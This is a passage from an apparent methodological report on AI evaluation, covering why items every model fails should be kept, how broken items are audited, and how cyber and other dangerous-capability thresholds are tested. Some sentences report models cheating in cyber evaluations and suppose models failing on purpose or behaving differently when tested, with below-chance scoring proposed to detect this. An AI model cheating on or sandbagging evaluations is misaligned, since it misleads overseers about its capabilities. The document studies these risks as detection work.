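An evaluator who drops the all-fail items can't estimate shared failures from the correlations between pairs of models, even if the correlations come from the full set of items. In the following example, three models take two tests of four items each, and 1 stands for a pass.

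| | Test 1: items 1 to 4 | Test 2: items 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Model B | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Model C | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

On both tests, each model fails half the items and each pair of models fails exactly one item together, so every pairwise statistic is the same. But all three models fail item 1 of the first test, while at least one model passes each item on the second. A user who can switch between the models can therefore find one that passes any item on the second test, but has no such option for item 1 of the first.

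*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that if all models fail a share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more often than 1 − β. In its data from 67 models on 330 mathematics questions, the best model scored 83.6%. All 67 failed 17 questions, or 5.2%, so even a perfect method for choosing among their answers would score only 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.3% of the questions, less than half the actual rate.

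If someone had dropped the 17 questions, at least one model would have answered each remaining question correctly. It would then seem that a user could avoid every error by choosing the right model for each question.

Chen uses a simple model to explain why pairs are misleading. Suppose a share π of the questions defeats every model, and each model fails any other question independently with probability α. The chance that all m models fail is

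β = π + (1 − π) × α^m

With π = 5% and α = 20%, one model fails 24% of the questions, two models both fail 8.8%, and five models all fail 5.03%. More models hardly lower the figure further. With only two models, over 40% of the all-fail questions are there by chance, so a small panel is a poor guide to which failures the models really share.

Multiple-choice questions that no model knows the answer to also rarely show up as all-fail items, because at least one model usually guesses right. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million. When 52 models answered 130 four-option science questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then gave models 79 of these questions without the options and found ten that every model failed.

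However, some of the ten failures may be due to the test rather than the models. A question that begins "which of the following" can have many correct answers once the answer options are removed, and a marker who expects only one will reject the others.

### How many all-fail items are broken

The possibility that an item is broken is the best argument for dropping all-fail items. Suppose 5% of a pool of 1,000 items are broken in a way that makes every model fail, and 10% of the valid items are too hard for every model. The pool then has 50 broken items and 950 valid ones, of which 95 are too hard. Of the 145 all-fail items, 50 are broken, or about a third. In general, if b is the share of items that are broken and h is the share of valid items that every model fails,

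broken share of all-fail items = b / [b + (1 − b) × h]

Even if only a small share of an evaluation's items are broken, they can make up a large share of the items every model fails, and that share grows as models improve.

| Valid items that every model fails | All-fail items that are broken, if 5% of the pool is broken |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

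The last rows fit the warning in Anthropic's guide about tasks that a frontier model fails 100 times out of 100. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the marking rule rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the problems and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, the score rose to 95%. The new tools may account for part of the 53-point rise, so it can't all be attributed to broken items.

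The guide also describes tasks that penalised models for following instructions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that the instructions for some of its tasks gave a target score to reach, but the marking rule required a higher one. A model that stopped at the target therefore failed, while one that ignored the instruction could pass.

In early 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Engineers had already screened the tasks once. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently across repeated runs, and found serious flaws in about 59% of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with. If all the other tasks were sound, about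 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers had kept only questions that leading models failed, also contained wrong answers in its key. The research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The organisers later reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that about 18% of the answers were disputed. Even the lower figure would make many of the models' apparent failures doubtful.

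These cases are a reason to suspect items that every model fails, but not to delete them all. In the example with 1,000 items, deleting them would remove 50 broken items but also 95 valid ones, the only items in the pool that reveal a failure shared by all the models.

### What statistical audits can find

Researchers can use models' results to look for broken items. The simplest method is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between models' scores on one item and their total scores on the other items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculated this correlation for 567 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, using 66 models. It was 0.84 for one good question. For some others it was close to zero or negative, which can mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

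Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more elaborate version on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with results from 114 models. They added two numbers to the IRT curve described earlier:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The new parameters are c, the chance that a very weak model passes, for example by guessing, and d, the chance that a very strong model passes. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, strong models will mostly give a different answer from the key, so d will be close to 0.

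For each item, they fitted one curve with d fixed at 1 and another with d fixed at 0, then compared how well each fit the results. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are more likely to fail the item than weaker ones. This comparison flagged 874 items. GPT‑5.4, a strong language model, then reviewed the answer keys and judged 81% of the flagged items to be wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, not counting matters of taste.

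In one arithmetic question, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key listed 150, and the correct answer, 240, was not among the options.

The method can also flag sound items. In a set of 165 expert-written science questions, it flagged six, apparently because weak models guessed while strong ones chose the same attractive wrong answer. Land and Bikel point out that the results alone cannot distinguish this from a wrong answer key, so they treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to change its answer.

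The method needs some models to pass an item and others to fail it. If all of them fail, the correlation is undefined. With c and d both at 0, the predicted chance of a pass is zero for every model. With d at 1 and c at 0, raising the difficulty can bring the predicted chance arbitrarily close to zero. Both curves therefore fit the results almost perfectly, and comparing them doesn't show whether the item is broken or just very hard. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items for this reason, because all the ordinary language models gave the same answer on them. Most of these were items that every model passed.

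They checked the 27 all-fail items by hand instead and found no sound item that the models had failed. They judged 22 to have the wrong answer marked as correct and the other five to be matters of taste.

This result supports the view that items every model fails are usually broken, but it comes from an unusual kind of test. Nearly all 27 items asked a model to choose the better of two responses. Even models that know nothing should be right about half the time, so more than 100 models will almost never all fail an item unless something leads them to choose the same answer. A wrong answer key is an obvious possible explanation. In most safety tests, a model has to write its own response and can't pass by guessing between two options, so a genuine failure by every model is much more likely.

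For some of the 27 items, it is debatable whether the models failed. Most came from a benchmark that tests whether models prefer an impressive style to correct content. In one, a user wanted a Java program that checks whether a number is a power of three. One response described a correct method in a single sentence but included no code, and it was marked as better. The other gave a complete working program but wrongly called a constant 3^20 when it is 3^19. Every model chose the program. Land and Bikel reasonably concluded that the answer key was wrong, since the user had asked for code. But a reviewer who cared mainly about factual errors might have called the models' choice a shared bias.

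### How to check an all-fail item

An evaluator who finds an item that every model fails should check it before deciding whether to keep it. Anthropic recommends writing a *reference solution* for every task, meaning a known correct response that should pass the marking rule. If the reference solution fails, the rule or the task needs fixing.

Checking whether a safety item can be passed is often easy, because a safe response usually exists even if no model gives it. If 20 models all fail the item about the fake bank message, the evaluator can write a short refusal and run the marking rule on it. If the refusal passes, the evaluator can then read what the models wrote. They may all have produced the message, or they may have declined in words that the rule did not cover.

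Evaluators need to read the responses because a reference solution can pass even when the grading rule is too strict. On CORE-Bench, a reference answer of "96.124991…" would have passed, but the rule would have rejected "96.12". Every task in SWE-bench comes with a human programmer's fix that passes the tests, but some of those tests reject other correct fixes. Anthropic's guide therefore adds the stricter requirement that two experts working independently would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a response. An item that fails this requirement needs clearer instructions or a clearer grading rule.

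Using another language model for the review is risky because it may share the failure under investigation. If every model in the panel gets the same fact wrong, the reviewing model will probably reject a correct answer key. Land and Bikel removed GPT‑5.4 from their panel and found that the ranking of suspicious items hardly changed, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out a bias common to all the models. Even a human-written reference can contain the same mistake. Knight and Leveson noted that if all 27 programs and their reference program had contained the same fault, the tests would not have revealed it.

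Some capability tasks have no reference solution because nobody has solved them yet. Experts can still check that the instructions are clear and the marking rule is fair. If a task passes these checks, a model's first success on it can serve as a warning. Until someone has checked an item that every model fails, the evaluator can leave it out of the published score and keep the item and the models' responses on file.

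## Items every model fails and the detection of capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability task that no model can do is most useful when a model first completes it, because that success is a warning that the developer's models now need stronger safeguards. Until then, the failures support the developer's claim that its models do not yet need them. An evaluator who drops the task loses both that evidence and the warning.

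### From a threat to a test

Evaluators design tests of dangerous capability by starting with a threat, such as a criminal who uses a model to take over a company's computer network. They work out what the criminal would have to do, turn those steps into tasks that a model can attempt safely, and decide what result would show that the model can do them. A model that falls short counts as below the capability threshold. In November 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a template for arguments that a model is below such a threshold. Its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists these as "inability" arguments.

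The choice of tasks can leave gaps in an evaluation. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, criticises existing cyber tests as ad hoc, with no systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. It proposes examining attacks from end to end, which helps evaluators find the phases their tests neglect.

The AI Security Institute's test "The Last Ones" covers a whole attack in this way. It uses a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the network has around 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it controls the network. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*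 divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

Nobody defends this network, and a model faces no penalty for setting off a security alert. The Institute points out that success on the range therefore doesn't show whether a model could attack a well-defended system. Failure is still strong evidence that it couldn't, because a model that cannot break into an unguarded network is unlikely to break into a guarded one. Failure on a test harder than the real threat is less useful for ruling out danger, because a model can fail it and still be dangerous.

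Anthropic used an easy test in this way in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. To rule out that a model had passed the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic considered it sufficient to test for an "earlier (i.e., less capable) checkpoint", a lesser ability that a model would reach first. If the model lacked that ability, Anthropic did not have to test for the greater one. This saves effort and leaves a margin for error, but only while models still fail the easier test.

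### Choosing items at the pass mark

If a medical school gave its final exam to first-year students, they would all fail most of it. The questions would still be useful, because the exam is meant to determine whether someone is ready to treat patients, and no first-year student is close to that point. Van der Linden's proposal to judge items by their information at the pass mark follows the same reasoning. It values an item for how well it separates people just above the mark from people just below it, regardless of where today's test-takers score.

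Suppose the threshold for a dangerous skill is at ability 3 and current models are near 0. One item has difficulty 0 and another has difficulty 3, and both have a discrimination of 1.5. The formula a²P(1 − P) gives the following values.

| Model's ability | Information, item of difficulty 0 | Information, item of difficulty 3 | Hard item divided by easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.024 | 0.04 |
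| 1 | 0.336 | 0.102 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.336 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.563 | 23 |

At the threshold, the hard item gives about 23 times as much information as the easy one. For a model at ability 1, it gives about a third as much as the easy item, and for current models it gives almost none. An evaluator who chooses items by their information about the current panel will therefore choose nearly the opposite of those needed to test for the threshold.

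The difference is large enough to change decisions. Suppose a developer has 25 items of difficulty 3 and raises an alarm if a model passes at least eight. A model at ability 3 passes each item half the time, so it fails to trigger the alarm only 2% of the time. A model at ability 2, which is safely below the threshold, passes each item 18% of the time and triggers a false alarm 7% of the time. With 25 items of difficulty 0, the two models pass 98.9% and 95.3% of the items. To miss the dangerous model only 3% of the time, the developer would have to set the alarm at 24 passes, and the model at ability 2 would then trigger it 67% of the time.

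A filter that keeps only items that separate current models would remove most of the hard items. A model at ability 0 has a 1.1% chance of passing an item of difficulty 3, so 20 such models would all fail it in a single round with probability 0.989^20, or about 80%. On average, five of the 25 hard items would survive because at least one model happened to pass them. With only five items, an alarm set at two passes would miss the dangerous model 19% of the time and give a false alarm for the model at ability 2 about 23% of the time. The problem shrinks slowly as models improve. If all 20 models had risen to ability 1, the filter would still delete 38% of the hard items.

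These figures assume that the developer knows how hard the items are. As in educational testing, the developer can't estimate an item's difficulty from the results if everyone fails it, and so needs another measure, such as how long human experts take. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the time estimates for more than a third of the tasks in one cyber suite come from timing experts, and the rest are experts' guesses. The Institute warns that human time is an inexact guide, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

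### How long the failures lasted

An item that every model fails is useful if models may soon pass it, and many such items have become passable within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but leading models scored under 1%, so the results barely distinguished one model from another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT‑6 Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Its successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, a result that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also attributes to a special set-up.

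FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, stayed difficult for a little longer. The best score was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to a report that month by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as having reached the ceiling of both this test and ARC-AGI-3.

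Neither games nor mathematics are dangerous in themselves, but the Institute's cyber ranges show the same pattern.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT‑5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
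| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT‑5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT‑6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT‑6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on a site with industrial control systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that no model had completed it when the Institute first tested GPT‑5.5. In April, an evaluator would have had good statistical grounds to delete it from the test collection. Within weeks, a later version of a model the Institute had already tested completed it. The Institute concludes that large jumps in capability don't always require a new model release.

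Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest range. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route planted by its designers. GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated equipment fault, and that GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The true success rate of GPT‑6.2 Astra is therefore very probably above 78%. Results across the three models went from no successes to success in every completed run, with no model in between, and a test suite without such a hard item would have missed the change.

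The Institute switched off the models' safeguards for this test, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up mistake gave GPT‑6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. These qualifications matter for judging how dangerous the model is, but GPT‑6.2 Astra still got through a network that Sol could not break into.

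People also remember the tests that models soon passed, so these examples don't show how long a typical all-fail item lasts. Some remain unsolved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". A filter that drops all-fail items would now remove those attacks from the evaluation, although a developer would especially want to know if a model began to succeed at them.

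### How much a failure proves

A model that fails a task ten times may still be able to do it. A model that fails n times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 3/n, the same bound that applies to the failure rate in the regression tests. This approximation is too high for small n, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate would look this way |
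|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | less than 0.001% |

Even a 5% success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker who can try 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Thesis9 puts the cost of GPT‑6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy at about $50, so 60 attempts at that price would cost about $3,000. A developer should therefore first decide what success rate would be dangerous, then make enough attempts to rule it out. Ruling out a rate of 10%, for example, takes 29 failures in a row.

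A low average success rate across a group of tasks doesn't rule out a high rate on one of them. A model that fails 50 tasks once each probably has an average success rate below 6%, but it might still solve one of them half the time. Similarly, if 20 models fail a task ten times each, the 200 failures mean that their average success rate on it is probably below 1.5%, but a model released next month could do much better.

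The limit also applies only to the set-up the evaluator used. A model can fail because it ran out of time, lacked a tool or lost track of its earlier work, and it might also fail on purpose. Getting a model to show what it can do is called *elicitation*, and it can change the result by much more than the uncertainty from a small number of attempts.

GPT‑6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the 99.9% to this surrounding software, the "harness". That is only partly right, since the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, on a test where earlier models had scored under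 1%. The amount of reasoning also made a large difference, as Astra's score with the standard software rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the highest. The highest-effort run cost about $26,000 instead of $48,000 because it solved the games in fewer actions.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models improve when they are allowed to work longer. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets far above the usual number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget on FrontierMath from one million tokens to ten million increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a budget almost 80 times the usual one also added about 12 points. On two other benchmarks, one of programming tasks and one of medical conversations, a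 larger budget added only about 0.3 points. A larger budget therefore does not always improve results, and evaluators cannot know in advance which of their tasks it would help with.

The cyber results were among those most sensitive to token budget. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Failures by a model that is still improving when its budget runs out are poor evidence that it lacks the skill. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, levelled off early and at a low score on The Last Ones. More tokens would probably not have helped it, so its failures there are good evidence that it lacked the skill.

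McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right. The relevant figure depends on the threat. An intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so feedback is realistic in a cyber test. Someone trying to make a new biological agent may wait weeks for a result or never get a clear one.

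They counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. This is sensible for describing trends, but too strict for detecting a threshold. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, as the newer Mythos Preview does on Cooling Tower, would meet this standard in only 47% of five-run tests, but would succeed at least once in 83% of them. When missing a danger could lead to serious harm, a single success should be enough to start an investigation. The evaluator should read the record of that run first, because the Institute has found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and a recorded pass may not show that the model can do the task.

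The Institute uses two token budgets for two purposes. When it compares models over time, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate how they differ. GPT‑5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and always solved the sixth once the limit was removed. The sixth task is useful for ranking models under the limit because some fail it, but a developer checking for a capability threshold needs the result without the limit.

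### Partial credit and smaller tasks

A long task can show progress before any model completes it if evaluators score the steps. Before April 2026, the column for The Last Ones contained only zeros because no model had taken over the whole network, but models differed in how far they got. In the April test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Pass/fail scoring alone would have given Opus 4.6 the same result as models that hardly got started.

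The number of steps can also suggest how close a complete attack is. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each step and stops at the first one it fails.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Small gains on single steps can therefore turn a task that models almost never complete into one they usually complete. A filter would remove the attack at the start of this table, where perhaps no model completes it, and the individual steps at the end, where nearly all models pass each one.

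Real attacks don't follow such a simple model. Under that model, an average of 16 steps would imply a complete attack about once in five runs, but none of Opus 4.6's ten runs completed the attack. Ten failures would happen by chance only about 9% of the time, so some steps were probably much harder than others. When one hard step stops every model, the average number of steps stays the same until a model gets past that step, and then the average can jump.

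Where a model gets stuck also affects what its failure means. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial systems. The Institute therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An evaluator could test this by starting the model with the office network already under its control.

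Evaluators can also test the parts of an attack as separate tasks. Models usually succeed at these before they can carry out the whole attack, so the tasks can give an earlier warning. Google's alert thresholds use the same idea. But success on every part doesn't prove that a model can carry out the whole. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to order the tasks or recover from their own mistakes. When Irregular tested Astra, the model succeeded every time on separate tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but attacks on fully hardened targets still failed.

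A model's failure on one part of an attack can rule out the whole attack only if the attack can't succeed without that part. Astra succeeded in 52% of Irregular's tasks on evading detection, and GPT‑5.6 Sol in 51%. These results would be reassuring if every realistic attack needed good evasion, but they are much less so if an attacker can choose a company that nobody is monitoring or try again after being caught.

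### When every new model passes a rule-out test

A model that fails a rule-out test is probably below the threshold, but a model that passes could be above or below it. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule out the capability in any of them.

Suppose a developer believes, before testing, that a model has a 20% chance of being above a threshold, and that 99% of models above it would pass a certain easy test. When the test is new, only 10% of models below the threshold pass it, and a failure lowers the chance that the model is above the threshold from 20% to 0.3%. Some years later, 95% of models below the threshold pass. A pass now raises the chance from 20% to only 21%. A failure would still lower it to about 5%, but very few models fail.

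Several tests of dangerous capability have reached this stage. The Decoder reports that every leading model since at least February 2026 has fully solved the AI Security Institute's basic cyber tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer help show that a model as strong as Astra is below a capability level. It also could not have shown that Astra was above OpenAI's Critical level, because it uses known software flaws and OpenAI defines that level by the ability to exploit unknown flaws or carry out new kinds of attack.

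Persuasion is another example. Anthropic tested whether models could run a covert influence campaign, using a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation, so the test cannot rule the ability out. Anthropic noted that the test appears saturated and uses simulations. The score is therefore only weak evidence that the model could manipulate real people.

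An evaluator who has kept a harder test that all models fail can use it at this point and immediately see how earlier models did on it. If the evaluator discarded that test because its scores didn't vary, they have to build a new one while a release is pending.

### What developers use now

Developers have responded to saturated tests partly by building harder ones and partly by relying more on judgement. In the clearest example, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on tests that rule a threshold in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes thresholds, in a table of capability levels with the protections that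 each would call for.

Anthropic says the thresholds turned out less clear than it had hoped. According to AiNews, it had expected them to be obvious points at which the whole industry would act, but found a "zone of ambiguity" around them. In April 2026, Anthropic also had to clarify its threshold for AI research after readers found the wording unclear. A sceptic could reply that a pass mark set in advance constrains a developer, while an overall assessment leaves the developer free to conclude that a model is safe enough. A test that every model passes constrains no one, which is a reason both to set a harder pass mark and to use judgement.

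The system card for Claude Mythos 5 shows how the approach works for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having reached its first level, for known weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards, so it no longer needs a test to show that the model is below that level. It judges that Mythos 5 has not reached the second level, for new weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

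For the second level, Anthropic relies heavily on tests with human participants. MCNAIR's outside review of the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a mixture of automated and human tests, and discusses how much the conclusion depends on the human ones. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for this level was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. Human tests come closer to measuring whether the model could replace rare experts, but a developer can't easily repeat them for every new version. Automated tasks that all models still fail would help fill the gap between human studies.

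For AI research, Anthropic now compares models with its own staff. It judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold partly because the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. This standard doesn't saturate when models pass a fixed set of tasks, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they can't see the work behind the comparison.

OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra weeks before it concluded that the model had reached it. It had rated earlier models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. The announcement reversed the burden of proof, which is reasonable when a test can no longer rule out a capability, because missing evidence then leads to more caution rather than less. Irregular's failed attacks on fully hardened targets do not contradict OpenAI's later finding. They come from one company's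 set of targets and one set-up, and "well-defended" can include systems that are not fully hardened.

OpenAI has also shown a good way to replace old tests. After it updated some of its tests of Astra's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), it kept the original section of the system card (OpenAI, 2026) and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Because the same model was tested on both versions, readers can tell how much of a later change in scores comes from the test and how much from the model. A developer who retires a saturated capability test could do the same by testing at least one model on both the old test and its replacement.

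Old tests are still useful after the leading models pass them, most obviously for evaluating models behind the frontier. The Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A test that the best closed models have just begun to pass may therefore still rule out a danger in open-weight models for some months. This matters especially because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

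Old tests can also show whether a developer has removed an ability. In October 2026, the Institute reported that leaving certain data out when training open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training could undo it. To check such a safeguard, an evaluator needs tasks that the model would pass without it. If the model fails them with the safeguard in place, the safeguard has worked, at least until someone retrains the model. A task that every model fails even without the safeguard would be no use here, because the model would fail it with or without the safeguard.

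Zero Energy may soon become an old test too, because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. It can't show whether GPT‑6.2 Astra is better at such attacks than GPT‑6 Astra, or rule out the skill in any model as strong as they are. The Institute said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and a real-time response to intruders. If the first models to try such a range all fail, that will be a reason to keep it.

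## Easy and hard items as checks on whether a score can be trusted

Evaluators can draw conclusions from a score only if it reflects how the model normally behaves. A model may act differently when it recognises a test, or it may have seen the answers in training. Items that nearly all ordinary test-takers pass, or nearly all fail, can expose these problems because an honest test-taker's results on them are predictable. Psychologists have long used such items to test people who may have a reason to seem ill.

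### Memory tests that honest patients pass

Someone claiming compensation for a head injury may exaggerate the damage. An ordinary memory test can't detect this, since real and feigned memory loss both produce a low score. Psychologists therefore add a *performance validity test*, which checks whether the person is making a genuine effort. In the most widely used one, the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), the person looks at 50 drawings of common objects and then picks the drawing they saw from each of 50 pairs. The examiner shows the drawings again and repeats the test, and can test a third time about 15 minutes later.

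The task looks harder than it is. As *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* explains, people who fake memory loss wrongly believe that a patient with a damaged memory couldn't do it. Gates, Metcalf and colleagues (2022), in *What are the predictors of TOMM failure in clinical TBI populations*, studied 491 patients with brain injuries, 82% of them severe. Only 48 scored below the standard cut-off of 45 correct answers in the second or third round, and among hospital inpatients who needed no interpreter, just 4 of 188 did.

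These items help identify patients who give wrong answers on purpose, even though someone choosing items to rank the patients by memory would drop most of the drawings. An honest patient who gets each pair right 98% of the time will score below 45 in a round about once in 2,000 tests, while someone who deliberately gets a fifth of the pairs wrong will do so 95% of the time.

The test is less accurate in practice, partly because people fake in different ways. *Non-credible symptom report in the clinical evaluation of adult ADHD* cites figures showing that the TOMM catches 56% of fakers and that 93% of honest people pass. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) gives averages of 69% and 90% for well-researched tests of this kind. Developers usually set the cut-off so that at most 10% of honest people fail.

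The chance that a patient who fails is faking also depends on how common faking is. With those averages, if 10% of patients are faking, only 43% of those who fail are faking. If 40% are faking, as may happen in court cases, the figure is 82%.

People also fail for other reasons. In the study by Gates and colleagues, 21 of 43 outpatients who needed an interpreter failed, compared with 21 of 230 who didn't need one. For older adults with dementia, *To adjust or not to adjust* found that the best cut-off for the second round was 32 or lower. Similarly, a model may fail easy items because it misunderstood the answer format or because the evaluator prompted it badly.

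Hard items can reveal faking about as well as easy ones. *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients* scored the easy and hard items of another picture test separately. It measured, in effect, the chance that a randomly chosen faker scores lower than a randomly chosen honest person, which was 0.95 for the easy items, 0.96 for the hard ones and 0.97 for both together.

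On a multiple-choice test, a score can even be lower than guessing would be likely to produce. A person who remembers none of the TOMM drawings should get about 25 of 50 pairs right by guessing, and has only a 1.6% chance of getting fewer than 18. According to *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia*, a score that low usually means that the person recognised some of the drawings and deliberately chose the wrong ones.

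The same check would work on dangerous-knowledge questions that are too hard for current models. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and would get ten or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A score of ten would suggest that the model knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, although a fault in the marking rule could also produce that score.

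### Answer patterns that don't fit the score

A *person-fit statistic* measures how well a test-taker's pattern of answers matches what an IRT model predicts for someone of the same ability. In the next example, three people take six items that all have a discrimination of 1.

| Item difficulty | Chance of a pass at ability 0 | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 88% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
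| −1 | 73% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Person-fit, l_z | | 0.9 | −1.9 | −7.5 |

When all items have the same discrimination, the ability estimate depends only on the number of passes, so all three people get an estimate of 0. But at that ability, the chance of giving exactly Ana's answers is 38%, compared with 0.7% for Ben's and about one in 430,000 for Cara's.

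The statistic in the last row, l_z, turns these probabilities into a standard scale:

l_z = (L − expected L) / standard deviation of L

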